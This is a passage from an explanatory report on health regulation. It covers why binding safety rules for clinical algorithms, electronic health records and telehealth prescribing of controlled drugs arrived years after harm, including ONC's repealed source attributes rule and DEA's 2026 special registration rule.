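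The algorithm did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict patients' costs, assuming that sicker people cost more. But partly because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on them than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict illness as well as cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have noticed the problem, because it appeared only in a comparison of thousands of patients.

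Practice Fusion, which supplied free health record software to small practices, deliberately misled doctors. According to the Department of Justice, an opioid manufacturer paid the company almost $1 million to create an alert about patients' pain. News reports and later court filings identified the manufacturer as Purdue Pharma. Its marketing staff helped design the alert, which steered doctors towards long-acting opioids while they thought they were seeing neutral medical advice. The alert appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and 2019.

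In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. About $26 million settled criminal charges under the Anti-Kickback Statute, which bans payments meant to influence purchases funded by federal health programmes. The rest settled civil claims, including allegations that the company had lied to get its software certified, so only part of the total relates to the alerts. As in the eClinicalWorks case, prosecutors relied on fraud laws, which do not cover a bad alert that a company designed honestly.

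### The source attributes rule

ONC proposed a rule on predictive tools, as part of a package called HTI-1, in April 2023. It issued the final version in January 2024 and gave developers until the end of that year to comply. From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool had to let users see 31 facts about it, which ONC called source attributes. They included:

- who had developed the tool and who had paid for it
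- what it predicted, for which patients, and when not to use it
- which data the developer had trained it on, and whether they represented the patients it would be used for
- how the developer had tested it for accuracy and fairness, and with what results
- how the developer would monitor and update it.

The list resembles a food label, and many people call it a model card. It also applied to outside companies' tools if the record developer supplied them as part of its certified product, according to ONC's *decision support interventions*, an explanatory page for developers. Hospitals also had to be able to record and change the attributes, for example to add results from a test on their own patients.

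A second requirement was that the developer analyse the risks of each predictive tool it supplied, including risks to validity, reliability, fairness, safety and privacy. It then had to take steps to reduce those risks, set policies for managing the data, and publish a summary of what it had done.

Like the usability tests of 2014, these were enforceable safety rules because Medicare money depended on certification. They also shared the main weakness of those tests, because they set no minimum standard of accuracy. If nobody had tested a tool outside the developer's own data, the developer could comply with that part of the rule by saying the information was not available. The rule would not have kept Epic's 2021 model off the market, but it would have let a hospital see whether any outsider had tested it.

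It is also uncertain whether disclosure would have exposed Practice Fusion. Starting with the 2014 Edition, certified software was already required to let users see who had funded an alert's development, and that requirement was in force the whole time the opioid alert was running.

The harm lag was just over five years counted from Obermeyer and colleagues' study in October 2019, or about three and a half years counted from the sepsis study. Neither study traced an injury to a particular patient, so both count as "well-documented harm" only on a generous reading. The adoption lag is less certain because the available surveys do not show when predictive models reached half of hospitals. More than half had them by 2023, so the lag was at least one year and perhaps several.

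### Why ONC repealed the rule

ONC proposed to repeal both requirements in December 2025, less than a year after they took effect. According to its explanation in the Federal Register (2025), developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. ONC also said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at one, or that disclosure had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm.

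ONC also withdrew its 2024 estimate that disclosure would help hospitals choose better sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. It concluded that these benefits were not appearing.

ONC also argued that the rule treated companies unequally. It covered developers of certified record software but not the many other technology companies selling similar tools to hospitals, and ONC acknowledged that it had limited power to treat them all alike. Finally, ONC said that the requirements were slowing innovation and cited President Trump's January 2025 order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. That order called for a review of measures taken under President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, although ONC had proposed the source attributes six months before Biden signed his order.

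The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which represents more than 6,000 specialists in health data, called the repeal premature. Its *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026) argued that ONC had misjudged who the attributes were for. It said their main readers were the hospital committees that decide whether to buy an AI tool and how staff should use it, which routinely ask suppliers for model cards. AMIA asked what literature ONC had reviewed and how it had monitored the rule. It also pointed out that developers had already done most of the work of complying, so repeal would save only the cost of keeping the information up to date.

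AMIA cited an American Medical Association survey in which 78 per cent of physicians said it would be useful to know how an AI tool's performance was monitored. This is evidence that doctors want the information, but not that they would use it. AMIA accepted that physicians may not always look at it, but said they would be more likely to distrust a tool's advice without it.

Neither side had enough evidence to show whether the rule worked. It had been in force for less than a year, and a hospital committee that rejects a product has no reason to publish its decision. ONC's failure to find examples is therefore weak evidence of how often committees used the attributes. If committees already ask for model cards, large hospitals may continue to get them without a rule, but small hospitals have less bargaining power. Products are also harder to compare without a standard format.

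ONC's most persuasive argument is about unequal treatment, since a hospital could buy one sepsis predictor with a label and another without. Extending the rule to every supplier would also have solved this problem, but ONC would have needed new powers from Congress.

ONC adopted the repeal in HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a health AI blog, reports that a large majority of commenters on the source attributes opposed removing them. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record software companies and had complained to ONC about the requirements, said it was still evaluating the rule but was pleased ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. From 28 December 2026, just under two years after they first had to comply, developers no longer have to disclose the attributes or manage the risks of their predictive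 tools. Pennic reports that certification will also no longer include checks on whether developers watch for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients and practices change.

ONC left in place the decision support rule that certified software must check for drug interactions and allergies when a doctor orders a drug. Its proposal also kept a requirement that the software let hospitals switch on predictive tools, but it would not require an explanation of those tools.

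According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC added in the final rule that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination. FDA claims authority over sepsis predictors, but it said in January 2026 that it would not enforce device law against some long-range risk scores. A hospital that buys one of these scores will have neither an FDA review nor a compulsory label to rely on, and the main federal rule that still applies is the one against discrimination.

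### What section 1557 requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the health department issued a rule applying this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI, simpler formulas and even paper flowcharts. The ban on discriminating through such tools took effect in July 2024. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals, clinics and insurers have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex or another protected characteristic as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

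The department's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule and can ultimately seek to cut off an organisation's federal funds, so section 1557 is binding. Biased software can injure people, but section 1557 is a borderline safety rule because its purpose is equal treatment. It also binds the organisations that use a tool, while the source attributes rule bound the companies that supplied it. Selling a biased algorithm to hospitals does not break section 1557 unless the developer itself receives federal health funds.

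The two rules were meant to work together, since a hospital could learn from the source attributes whether a tool used race or sex as an input. When the Office for Civil Rights judges whether a hospital has made reasonable efforts, it considers the hospital's size and resources, and whether the developer gave the hospital information about possible discrimination. After the repeal, a hospital may have to ask for that information in its contract. A hospital that never receives it will have more trouble detecting bias, and may also find it easier to argue that its efforts were reasonable.

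The duty to look for protected characteristics would not have exposed the racial bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found, because that algorithm did not use race as an input. The general ban could still apply, but somebody would first have to compare outcomes across thousands of patients, as the researchers did. Section 1557 also does not require a tool to be accurate, so a sepsis predictor that missed two-thirds of cases in every patient group would comply.

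## Why did a telehealth rule ordered in 2008 arrive only in December 2026?

In the software cases, a technology usually spread before binding rules arrived. With telehealth, the treatment of patients by video, telephone or online message, the restriction on prescribing addictive drugs came first. Congress restricted online prescribing of these drugs in 2008, when few doctors saw patients remotely, and DEA suspended the restriction in March 2020, just as most doctors began to do so. The December 2026 rule creates a permanent exception that Congress ordered in 2008 along with the restriction.

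### Ryan Haight and the 2008 Act

Ryan Haight, an 18-year-old Californian, died in February 2001 from an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller. He had bought it from an online pharmacy, and the doctor who prescribed it had never examined him. His mother campaigned for a law against such sales, and Congress passed the Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act in October 2008.

The Act applies to controlled substances, drugs that federal law restricts because people misuse them or become addicted to them. The law sorts them into five schedules. Drugs in Schedule I, such as heroin, have no accepted medical use. Schedule II contains the riskiest medicines, including oxycodone and Adderall, a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Schedules III to V include buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction, and the anxiety drug Xanax.

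Since April 2009, the Act has required a clinician to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing any of these drugs online. A clinician who skips the examination violates federal drug law, so this is an enforceable safety rule. But one examination is enough indefinitely, even if it concerned a different illness, according to the fourth extension of the pandemic suspension in the Federal Register (2025).

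Congress also wrote seven exceptions for telemedicine, listed in DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2025). Four cover particular settings, such as when the patient is in a registered hospital or with another registered clinician. A fifth applies during a public health emergency. Outside an emergency, an ordinary doctor treating a patient at home could use only the remaining two, and both depended on DEA writing regulations. One was a special registration for doctors with a legitimate need to prescribe remotely. The other let DEA and the health department jointly approve further circumstances.

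The 2008 Act required DEA to write the regulations for the special registration but set no deadline. In October 2018 Congress passed the SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Act, a law on the opioid crisis, which gave the agency one year. DEA had not even proposed the regulations when the year ended. Neither law penalized DEA for being late, and doctors could not apply for the registration because it did not yet exist.

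The delay probably attracted little attention because it affected few people. Only about 15 per cent of office-based physicians used telemedicine in 2019. The DEA also had reason to be cautious, since its job is to prevent the diversion of medicines into illegal use and it would have been loosening a prescribing rule during an opioid epidemic.

### What the states required

Most telehealth visits don't involve controlled drugs, and states regulate those visits largely under their existing rules for doctors. A doctor generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is.

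In April 2014 the Federation of State Medical Boards adopted a model policy for telemedicine. It allowed doctors to begin treating new patients remotely but held them to the same standard of care as in person. An online questionnaire alone was not enough to justify a prescription. The policy was binding only in states that adopted it. It was written for licensed clinicians, so it did not address chatbots that offer therapy.

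In April 2015 the Texas medical board adopted a stricter rule, which required a doctor to examine a new patient face to face before prescribing any drug. A video examination counted only if the patient was at a medical site. Teladoc, a company that connects patients with doctors by telephone and video, sued under antitrust law, arguing that the doctors on the board were using safety as a reason to shut out competitors. Two months earlier, the Supreme Court had held that a licensing board run by members of the profession is immune to antitrust suits only if the state actively supervises it.

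A federal judge blocked the Texas rule in May 2015, days before it was due to take effect. The court never reached a final judgment on whether the rule was lawful, because in 2017 the Texas legislature allowed doctors to start treating patients remotely and Teladoc dropped the case. A binding safety rule failed because of who had written it, and no one settled whether telephone consultations with strangers were safe.

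### The suspension of March 2020

The health secretary declared COVID-19 a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, which triggered the Act's emergency exception. In two letters that March, DEA allowed clinicians to prescribe drugs in Schedules II to V by video to patients they had never met in person, and to prescribe buprenorphine for opioid addiction after a telephone call. The Act itself allows for emergencies, so clinicians who relied on the letters were obeying the law rather than benefiting from enforcement discretion.

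Medicare also began paying for remote visits to patients at home, and many states relaxed their licensing rules. According to a 2022 analysis by the research group KFF and Epic's research arm, telehealth's share of outpatient visits rose from less than 1 per cent before the pandemic to 13 per cent between March and August 2020. A year later it had fallen to 8 per cent. In mental health and addiction treatment, telehealth's share fell only from 40 per cent to 36 per cent over the same year.

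The share of doctors who offer telehealth has held up better than the share of visits conducted remotely. *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026) cites a federal report that 80 per cent of office-based physicians used telemedicine in 2024.

The best available figure for controlled drugs comes from unpublished data on 258 health care organisations, which an interested party summarised for DEA. Clinicians who had not examined the patient in person wrote more than 7 million of an estimated 44.6 million prescriptions for controlled substances in 2024, or about 16 per cent. Outsiders cannot check that estimate, but even if the true figure is half that, millions of prescriptions would have broken the law without the suspension.

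### Done and Cerebral

Some companies built businesses on the suspension. Done, a Californian start-up, charged patients a monthly fee for ADHD treatment. In June 2024 federal agents arrested its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody. Prosecutors accused them of arranging prescriptions for more than 40 million stimulant pills, often without a legitimate medical purpose, and linked overdoses and deaths to the easy access. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted both in November 2025.

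Cerebral, a larger mental health company, stopped prescribing most controlled drugs in 2022 after a federal investigation began. In November 2024 it agreed to pay about $3.65 million to avoid prosecution. The government said the company had pushed its clinicians to prescribe stimulants because patients who received them were more likely to keep paying.

Neither case depended on the examination requirement. Federal drug law has long required every prescription for a controlled substance to serve a legitimate medical purpose, and DEA never suspended that duty. Like the general duties that apply to medical AI, it let prosecutors act against clear abuse, but only years after the pills were dispensed.

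### Did looser prescribing do more harm or good?

Total overdose deaths don't show what effect the suspension had. They rose from about 71,000 in 2019 to about 108,000 in 2022 and then fell to about 80,000 in 2024, while the suspension stayed in force from March 2020 onwards. Most of the deaths involved illegally made fentanyl, which telehealth companies don't supply.

The evidence on buprenorphine is more useful and mostly reassuring. Jones, Shoff and colleagues reported in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2023 that, among Medicare patients with opioid addiction, those who received telehealth treatment during the pandemic had about a third lower odds of dying from an overdose. The patients were not randomly assigned, and those who kept video appointments may have had more stable lives to begin with. Tanz, Jones and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* the same year that buprenorphine was involved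 in 2.6 per cent of opioid overdose deaths between July 2019 and June 2021, and that its share did not rise after the rules loosened.

Stimulants are harder to judge. Federal researchers found that the share of privately insured young women and men in their late twenties to early forties who filled a stimulant prescription rose by more than 10 per cent between 2020 and 2021. The rise could reflect more adults getting a diagnosis they had long needed or more getting pills from companies like Done, and prescription counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

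In its 2025 proposal, DEA relied partly on a survey in which 75 per cent of physicians felt that telemedicine limited their ability to tell whether a patient was misusing prescription drugs or at risk of doing so. Quest Diagnostics, which sells laboratory tests, had paid for the survey, and DEA acknowledged that this might have biased it. The survey did not measure injuries to patients.

Medicare's pandemic telehealth rules lapsed on 30 September 2025, and over the next 17 days telemedicine visits in the traditional Medicare programme fell by 24 per cent. In several states, including Florida and New York, the fall was close to or above 40 per cent. These visits stopped because Medicare might not pay for them, so the figures are only a rough guide to what would happen if doctors could no longer prescribe remotely.

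### Two proposals and four extensions

DEA published its first proposals in March 2023, more than three years after the missed deadline. They used the exception for jointly approved circumstances rather than creating the special registration. Clinicians could have prescribed up to 30 days of buprenorphine or of many Schedule III to V drugs before seeing a patient in person, but stimulants and most opioids would again have required an in-person examination first.

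The two proposals drew 38,369 comments. DEA correctly described the proposals as widening access compared with the rules before the pandemic. But patients and doctors in 2023 compared them with the access they had had for the previous three years, which the proposals would have reduced. This seems to be the main reason the second half of the delay lasted so long.

The emergency was due to end on 11 May 2023. The day before, DEA and the health department extended the suspension to November. They extended it again in October 2023, November 2024 and December 2025, each time because no permanent rule was ready. They published the fourth extension on 31 December 2025, the day the third expired, and skipped public comment because there was no time for it.

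DEA finally proposed the special registration in January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. The law firm McDermott doubted that the new administration would go ahead (*DEA Releases Long-Awaited Telehealth Special Registration Proposal, but Adoption Is Uncertain*, 2025). It did, but the final version only went to the White House on 25 August 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *DEA sends final telehealth prescribing rule to White House for review*).

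DEA and the health department also issued two narrower final rules in January 2025. One lets clinicians start buprenorphine treatment remotely, and the other covers veterans already examined by another clinician in the veterans' health system. Both took effect on 31 December 2025 after delays (Steinberg and Watkins, 2026, *DEA and HHS Extend Telemedicine Prescribing Flexibilities Through 2026*). Clinicians had little reason to use either, because the temporary suspension allowed the same prescriptions with fewer conditions.

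### What the final rule requires

The DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* appeared on 2 December 2026. It creates two kinds of registration and applies only to clinicians who prescribe controlled drugs to patients they have never examined in person.

The Telemedicine Prescribing Registration covers Schedules III to V. The Advanced Telemedicine Prescribing Registration adds Schedule II, but only specialists can get it. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) lists the seven eligible fields: psychiatry, hospice care, palliative care, long-term care, paediatrics, neurology and oncology. Psychiatric nurse practitioners and physician assistants qualify with either a certificate in the specialty or a formal agreement with a registered physician. A family doctor cannot use either registration to prescribe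 Adderall by video to a patient they have never met. The same applies to Vicodin, which DEA moved from Schedule III to Schedule II in 2014.

Applicants must already have an ordinary DEA registration. Unless an exemption applies, they also need a State Telemedicine Registration from DEA for each state where they treat patients. Each one costs $55 for three years. The laws of both the clinician's state and the patient's state still apply.

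Before prescribing, clinicians must check prescription drug monitoring programmes, the state databases that show which controlled drugs a patient has already obtained. They must also verify the patient's identity and keep records of it. Clinicians and pharmacies must eventually report data on these prescriptions to the DEA.

The final rule is looser than the 2025 proposal in most respects.

| Issue | January 2025 proposal | Final rule |
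|---|---|---|
| Telehealth companies | Separate registration for many online platforms | No registration for now |
| Limit on Schedule II | Remote prescriptions under half of a clinician's Schedule II total | No limit |
| Location for Schedule II | Clinician and patient in the same state | No such requirement |
| Database checks | Every state, after three years | The patient's and clinician's states, states that share data with either, and any state where the clinician has reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription |
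| Oncologists | Not among the listed specialists | Eligible to prescribe Schedule II drugs |

DEA dropped the nationwide check because it concluded that the check was impractical for doctors. The decision not to register platforms matters more for safety. In the proposal, DEA had argued that companies which advertise for patients, match them with their own clinicians and charge a subscription are central to supplying the drugs. It reported that some of these companies rewarded clinicians for prescribing, and that some clinicians lost access to their patients' records when they left a platform. The final rule registers only the clinicians, so a business like Done would not itself need DEA's permission to operate, though prosecutors could still charge its executives afterwards.

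The duties arrive in stages:

- On 1 January 2027 the rule takes effect, but clinicians can go on prescribing under the pandemic terms without a special registration.
- Around 15 June 2027 DEA expects to open applications.
- On 15 August 2027 the pandemic terms end, except for clinicians who have applied by then and are waiting for a decision.
- From 1 January 2028 prescriptions must carry the new registration details, pharmacies must report data, and clinicians must meet the new rules on storing records.
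- From 1 January 2032 clinicians must send DEA annual reports on their remote prescribing.

In effect, the final rule contains a fifth extension of seven and a half months.

### Supporters and critics

DEA (2026) presented the rule as a way to balance access to care with preventing diversion. Most medical associations agreed. The American Medical Association's *DEA strikes balance in telemedicine rule for controlled substances* welcomed the end of the 50 per cent limit and a change that lets patients prove their identity without government ID. Psychiatric News' *New Rule Allows Controlled Substance Prescribing Via Telehealth* (2026) cites the American Psychiatric Association's earlier warning that the limit "could lead to significant disruptions in patient care". ABHW (2026), which represents insurers that cover mental health and addiction treatment, also supported the new registration.

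The telehealth industry's lobby, ATA Action (2026), called the rule a landmark but wants changes. It objects that primary care doctors cannot prescribe Schedule II drugs, which matters in areas with few psychiatrists. It also complains that DEA gave pharmacists no guidance on which remote prescriptions to treat as suspicious, so a cautious pharmacist may refuse a legitimate one. Its complaint about the database checks is also reasonable, because a clinician cannot easily predict where DEA will later decide a patient might have gone.

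Critics who worry about safety have been less prominent since publication. Backus quotes Dan Reck, who runs a chain of addiction clinics and told DEA in 2023 that some telemedicine companies would become "buprenorphine mills" without regular in-person visits and drug tests. Reck's clinics compete with those companies, while ATA Action represents them. The studies of buprenorphine deaths so far don't support Reck's fear, but they mostly cover the early pandemic, before many of the companies had grown.

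Sid Khurana, a psychiatrist in Las Vegas, described the opposite risk to Backus. A patient in rural Nevada might have to drive six hours for an examination, and some patients would give up treatment instead.

### How long was the lag?

The harm lag was about eight years, from Haight's death in February 2001 to April 2009, when clinicians had to start obeying the Act. The adoption lag was about minus 11 years, because the share of office-based physicians using telemedicine did not pass half until 2020. The 2020 date is for all telemedicine, since no survey shows when half of doctors began using it to prescribe controlled drugs.

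The examination requirement was suspended for almost the whole period of mass telehealth use, so the lag of minus 11 years overstates lawmakers' foresight. The wait for a permanent rule designed for mass telehealth is about seven years, measured from 2020 to August 2027, by which time new remote prescribers will need to have applied for a special registration. The wait for the registration itself is longer, because Congress ordered it in 2008. DEA will receive the first annual reports from clinicians who hold it no earlier than 2032.

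## How do the four lags compare, and what ended them?

Device software and decision support each involve two separate rules, so the four technologies give six cases. Five have had a binding rule. The sixth lag has not ended, because no rule written for decision support requires a review before sale.

| Case | Wide use | First documented harm | Compliance date | Adoption lag | Harm lag | Triggering event | Does the rule still stand? |
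|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device software design | Mid-1980s (a guess) | June 1985, Therac-25 overdose | June 1997 | About 12 years | 12 years | FDA's studies of recalls | Yes, reworded in February 2026 |
| Device cybersecurity | Unknown | None found before the rule | March 2023 | Unknown | None, as the rule came first | None | Yes |
| Health record usability testing | 2013 | 2005, Pittsburgh study | 2014 | About 1 year | 9 years | Probably the Institute of Medicine's 2011 report | In part: developers will reportedly attest instead of testing |
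| Decision support transparency | By 2023 | October 2019, racial bias study | January 2025 | At least 1 year | 5 years | No single event | No, repealed from 28 December 2026 |
| Decision support premarket review | By 2023 | October 2019, same study | None | At least 3 years so far | More than 7 years so far | None | No rule yet |
| Telehealth prescribing | 2020 | February 2001, Ryan Haight's death | April 2009 | Minus 11 years | 8 years | Haight's death | Yes, but suspended since March 2020 |

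The adoption lags range from −11 to 12 years with no obvious pattern, partly because outside events determined when some of these technologies spread. Hospitals bought record software when Congress paid them to, and doctors took up telehealth when a pandemic closed their offices. Five of the six cases have a harm lag, and these lags are closer together. Their median is between eight and nine years, however long the censored case lasts.

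The most likely trigger for usability testing was the Institute of Medicine's report of November 2011, though this is an inference. Docnotes' *Deregulating Health IT Safety* (2026), a blog post on the certification rules, dates the programme's safety standards to that report, and ONC issued the usability criterion ten months after it.

### How firm are the dates?

The dates of wide use are the least certain, particularly for device software and predictive models. Nobody seems to have established when networked devices came into wide use. If it was no earlier than 2005, when FDA issued its first guidance on them, the adoption lag for cybersecurity was at most 18 years.

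Some compliance dates depend on which rule counts as the first. If the examination requirement, which Congress aimed at online pharmacies, doesn't count as a telehealth rule, the first such rule is DEA's special registration. Its compliance date of August 2027 would change the adoption lag from minus 11 years to about 7, and the harm lag from 8 years to about 26.

Decision support has a similar problem in the other direction, because its harm lag falls from 5 years to about minus 5 if the 2014 duty to disclose who had funded an alert counts as the first transparency rule. The argument against counting it is that it did not require developers to disclose how they had trained or tested a predictive model.

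Even the smaller change of using the four-year harm lag for health records, which starts at FDA's 2010 count of injuries, moves the median for all the cases to between seven and eight years. A gap of three or four years between two rows therefore means little. It is safer to say that in four of the five cases with a rule, someone had documented harm years before companies or clinicians had to comply.

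### What turns an event into a law?

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon published a theory of policymaking based on interviews with people who worked on health care and transport policy. He described three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains the troubles competing for officials' attention, the policy stream contains the solutions specialists have worked out, and the politics stream covers who holds power and what they believe voters want. A policy window opens when someone can join a problem to an available solution while the politics are favourable, and it usually closes soon afterwards.

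Officials learn about problems from statistics and reviews of existing programmes, but Kingdon thought such evidence often needed a push from a "focusing event", which could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. KFF Health News reported that ONC officials discussed the last possibility, wondering whether software would have to injure a relative of someone in Congress.

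Kingdon's definition of a focusing event was too loose to test, and Thomas Birkland tightened it in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes his "potential focusing event" as sudden and fairly rare, causing harm or revealing that harm is possible. It affects a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland called it "potential" because nobody can predict how much attention an event will attract. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also attract enormous attention but seldom lead to a law, because opposing sides fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem.

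In the conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) criticised his own earlier theory as too mechanical. He had assumed that an event teaches people what the real problem is. He now argued that a large event becomes a symbol, to which advocates attach whatever meaning suits the policy they want. Thalidomide is a good example. According to *New Rules for New Drugs*, the image of Frances Kelsey heroically refusing to approve the drug sustained strict drug regulation until the AIDS crisis.

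Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, on the 1938 Act, connects such events to an older argument about where regulation comes from. In the tragedy account, a dramatic event exposes the dangers of an unrestrained market, the public protests, and politicians respond with rules. The competing theory, capture, holds that regulated companies bend the rules to their own advantage. The tragedy account is hard to refute because scholars count such different things as tragedies, including the Bhopal gas leak, the thalidomide births and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*.

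The 1938 Act fits the tragedy account better than most, but the case for legislation also depended on how the deaths were reported. According to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, the secretary of agriculture wrote a report that presented the deaths as avoidable and called for a change in the law. It included a letter and photograph from the Nidiffer family, who had lost a child. Lawmakers then redrafted their stalled bill based on the report.

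### Testing three conditions

These accounts suggest three conditions that could help an event lead to a rule: people can trace the harm to one product, someone has already drafted a remedy, and an agency already has the authority to impose it. Six cases are too few to prove that any of these conditions matters, especially since five of the six ended in a rule. But a case can show that a condition is unnecessary if a rule was adopted without it.

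Traceable harm did not guarantee a quick rule. The Therac-25 overdoses and Ryan Haight's death had the clearest single sources, yet the rules took 12 and 8 years to arrive. Three other cases got a rule without a comparable victim. Traceability may have more influence on what a law contains than on when it passes. Congress built the Ryan Haight Act around what had gone wrong in his case.

The existence of a drafted remedy fits the record better as an explanation. When the Therac-25 injured its first patients, FDA had no draft rule on design, and it did not publish one until 1993. By contrast, FDA's recommendations and a similar bill already existed when Congress made cybersecurity compulsory. But device review has existed as a remedy for untested decision support since 1976, and although FDA used it on a sepsis predictor in 2024, most such tools still reach hospitals without it.

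The regulator's existing authority seems to have the largest effect on speed. ONC could write certification rules without going back to Congress, and its final rule on transparency appeared in the Federal Register on 9 January 2024, nine months after the proposal. FDA did not get power over device design until 1990, five years after the first overdose. Within a year of the Institute of Medicine's report, ONC used its own authority to require usability testing. The report's proposed independent body to investigate accidents needed Congress and was never created.

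However, agencies often do not use their authority. FDA could have applied device law to health record software for about 30 years before Congress excluded most of that software from the law. DEA took 18 years to create its telemedicine registration, despite an explicit instruction to do so.

The source of an agency's authority may also affect how long a rule survives. ONC made the usability and transparency rules under its general power to set certification criteria, and it has since weakened one and repealed the other. Congress addressed device design, cybersecurity and remote prescribing directly in statutes, and the rules based on those statutes all remain law, although the remote prescribing rule is suspended. This is weak evidence, because ONC made both changes in a single rule under one administration.

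### Why health record errors never became a focusing event

The scattered, gradual injuries from health record software fail almost every part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and the public and policymakers never discovered them at the same time. DeLeo and colleagues note that public health problems usually become known gradually, as evidence accumulates. After comparing case numbers for five infectious diseases with mentions in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* since 1995, they concluded that even COVID-19, which had a profound effect on both, was not strictly a focusing event. But they also found that evidence can have the effect of a sudden disaster if it accumulates quickly enough, as it did with Ebola in 2014. Evidence of injuries from health record software hardly accumulated at all.

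One reason is that each error looked like an isolated lapse. KFF Health News describes a patient in Vermont who died after a doctor's order for a brain scan never got from the computer to the laboratory. To tell whether the software was regularly losing orders, somebody would have to collect similar cases from many hospitals.

Users were also easy to blame, and FDA's policy encouraged this by treating the doctor as the safeguard against computer errors. When FDA's Jeffrey Shuren listed the causes of reported incidents in December 2010, he included user errors, design flaws, inadequate testing and poor connections with other systems. User errors and design flaws are hard to separate, because a bad design makes user errors more likely.

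Contracts made it harder for customers to correct that impression. Justin Starren, who directed a data science centre at Northwestern University, told KFF Health News that vendors explicitly forbade customers from publicising problems. A hospital that found a dangerous fault might have been unable to warn others using the same product. Congress restricted these gag clauses in the Cures Act of 2016, and in 2020 ONC made the ban a condition of certification. The ban appears to have survived this year's cuts. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the HTI-5 final rule, lists changes to five sets of conditions for developers, not including the one on communications.

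Don Rucker, who ran ONC while it was drafting the ban on gag clauses, argued that hospitals would now share problems freely, reducing the need for mandatory reporting. That was optimistic because, as Starren pointed out, a hospital that admits its software might be killing people can expect lawsuits, and the ban does nothing to reduce that fear. ONC also said that the problem reports it received would be exempt from freedom of information requests, because Congress had given them the same legal protection as tax returns.

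Finally, nobody collected the cases nationally. In September 2009 attendees at a meeting, mostly AMIA members, proposed a databank of deaths, injuries and near misses. KFF Health News and *Fortune* found that at least a dozen expert commissions, federal panels and medical associations later called for something similar, and that all the proposals failed because of industry objections or bureaucratic inertia. Some critics see this as regulatory capture.

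The people involved gave less clear-cut explanations. Doug Fridsma, formerly ONC's chief scientist, mentioned disputes over who would pay for a safety centre and whether anyone would use its data to punish companies. Karen DeSalvo, who ran ONC when Congress blocked the centre, said she did not know whether something sinister had happened or too few people had cared. ONC also had six directors in the ten years from 2009, which probably made the centre harder to establish. Capture theory can explain the outcome, but so can the tragedy account, because no disaster forced the parties to settle their differences.

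A current Medicare pilot called WISeR illustrates the value of central records, since an individual patient would know only about the decision in their own case. In the pilot, AI companies in six states help decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records and released a second batch in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI in Texas approved 62 per cent of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed the requests. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the software had not.

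### What FDA's incident reports miss

MAUDE, FDA's public database of device incidents, was the nearest thing to a national record. It is known to be incomplete, but nobody has a good measure of how much is missing. GAO estimated that FDA heard about fewer than 1 per cent of serious hospital incidents, but that estimate predates the reporting duties of 1990 and cannot be assumed to hold for later years.

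For health record software, reporting was voluntary in practice. FDA had counted 260 reports by February 2010 and about 370 by that December. The 370 reports covered almost three years, or about 125 a year nationwide. Shuren again described them as a small percentage of the real total.

A rough comparison suggests that he was right. Ratwani and colleagues linked software design to 609 potentially harmful medication problems at three institutions over five years, according to KFF Health News. That is about 122 a year, almost as many as the FDA received from every hospital and clinic in the United States. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the institutions' reports came from later years and included confusing designs as well as malfunctions. But those reports covered only medication, and hospital staff do not report everything either.

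Under-reporting made regulation less likely, because it helped ONC dismiss FDA's evidence as anecdotal. It also means the true harm lag for health records may be longer than nine years.

### Rules that came without a disaster

The cybersecurity requirement is the clearest exception to the tragedy account. Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal a possible harm, so the 2008 laboratory attack on a defibrillator and the 2017 pacemaker recall might qualify. But Congress acted more than 14 years after the attack and five years after the recall, and Birkland looked for effects within two years in his original studies.

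Kingdon's streams model explains the timing better. FDA had a solution ready, and Congress attached the cybersecurity section to the annual spending law it had to pass in December 2022. This policy window opened on a more or less predictable date and didn't depend on anyone being harmed. The section covered only new applications, so manufacturers didn't have to pay to alter devices already in use, which probably reduced their opposition.

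The transparency rule for decision support also came without a disaster, but it lasted less than two years. Most commenters opposed its repeal, but there were few of them. Docnotes counted 298 distinct comments on the whole HTI-5 proposal, whereas DEA received 6,475 on its 2025 plan for telehealth registrations, after more than 38,000 on its two earlier proposals. The DEA totals may include duplicates, but the difference is still very large. People who might lose a prescription know they have something at stake, while a patient whom an inaccurate model overlooks will probably never find out.

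## Why do safety rules trail new technology, and is the delay ever justified?

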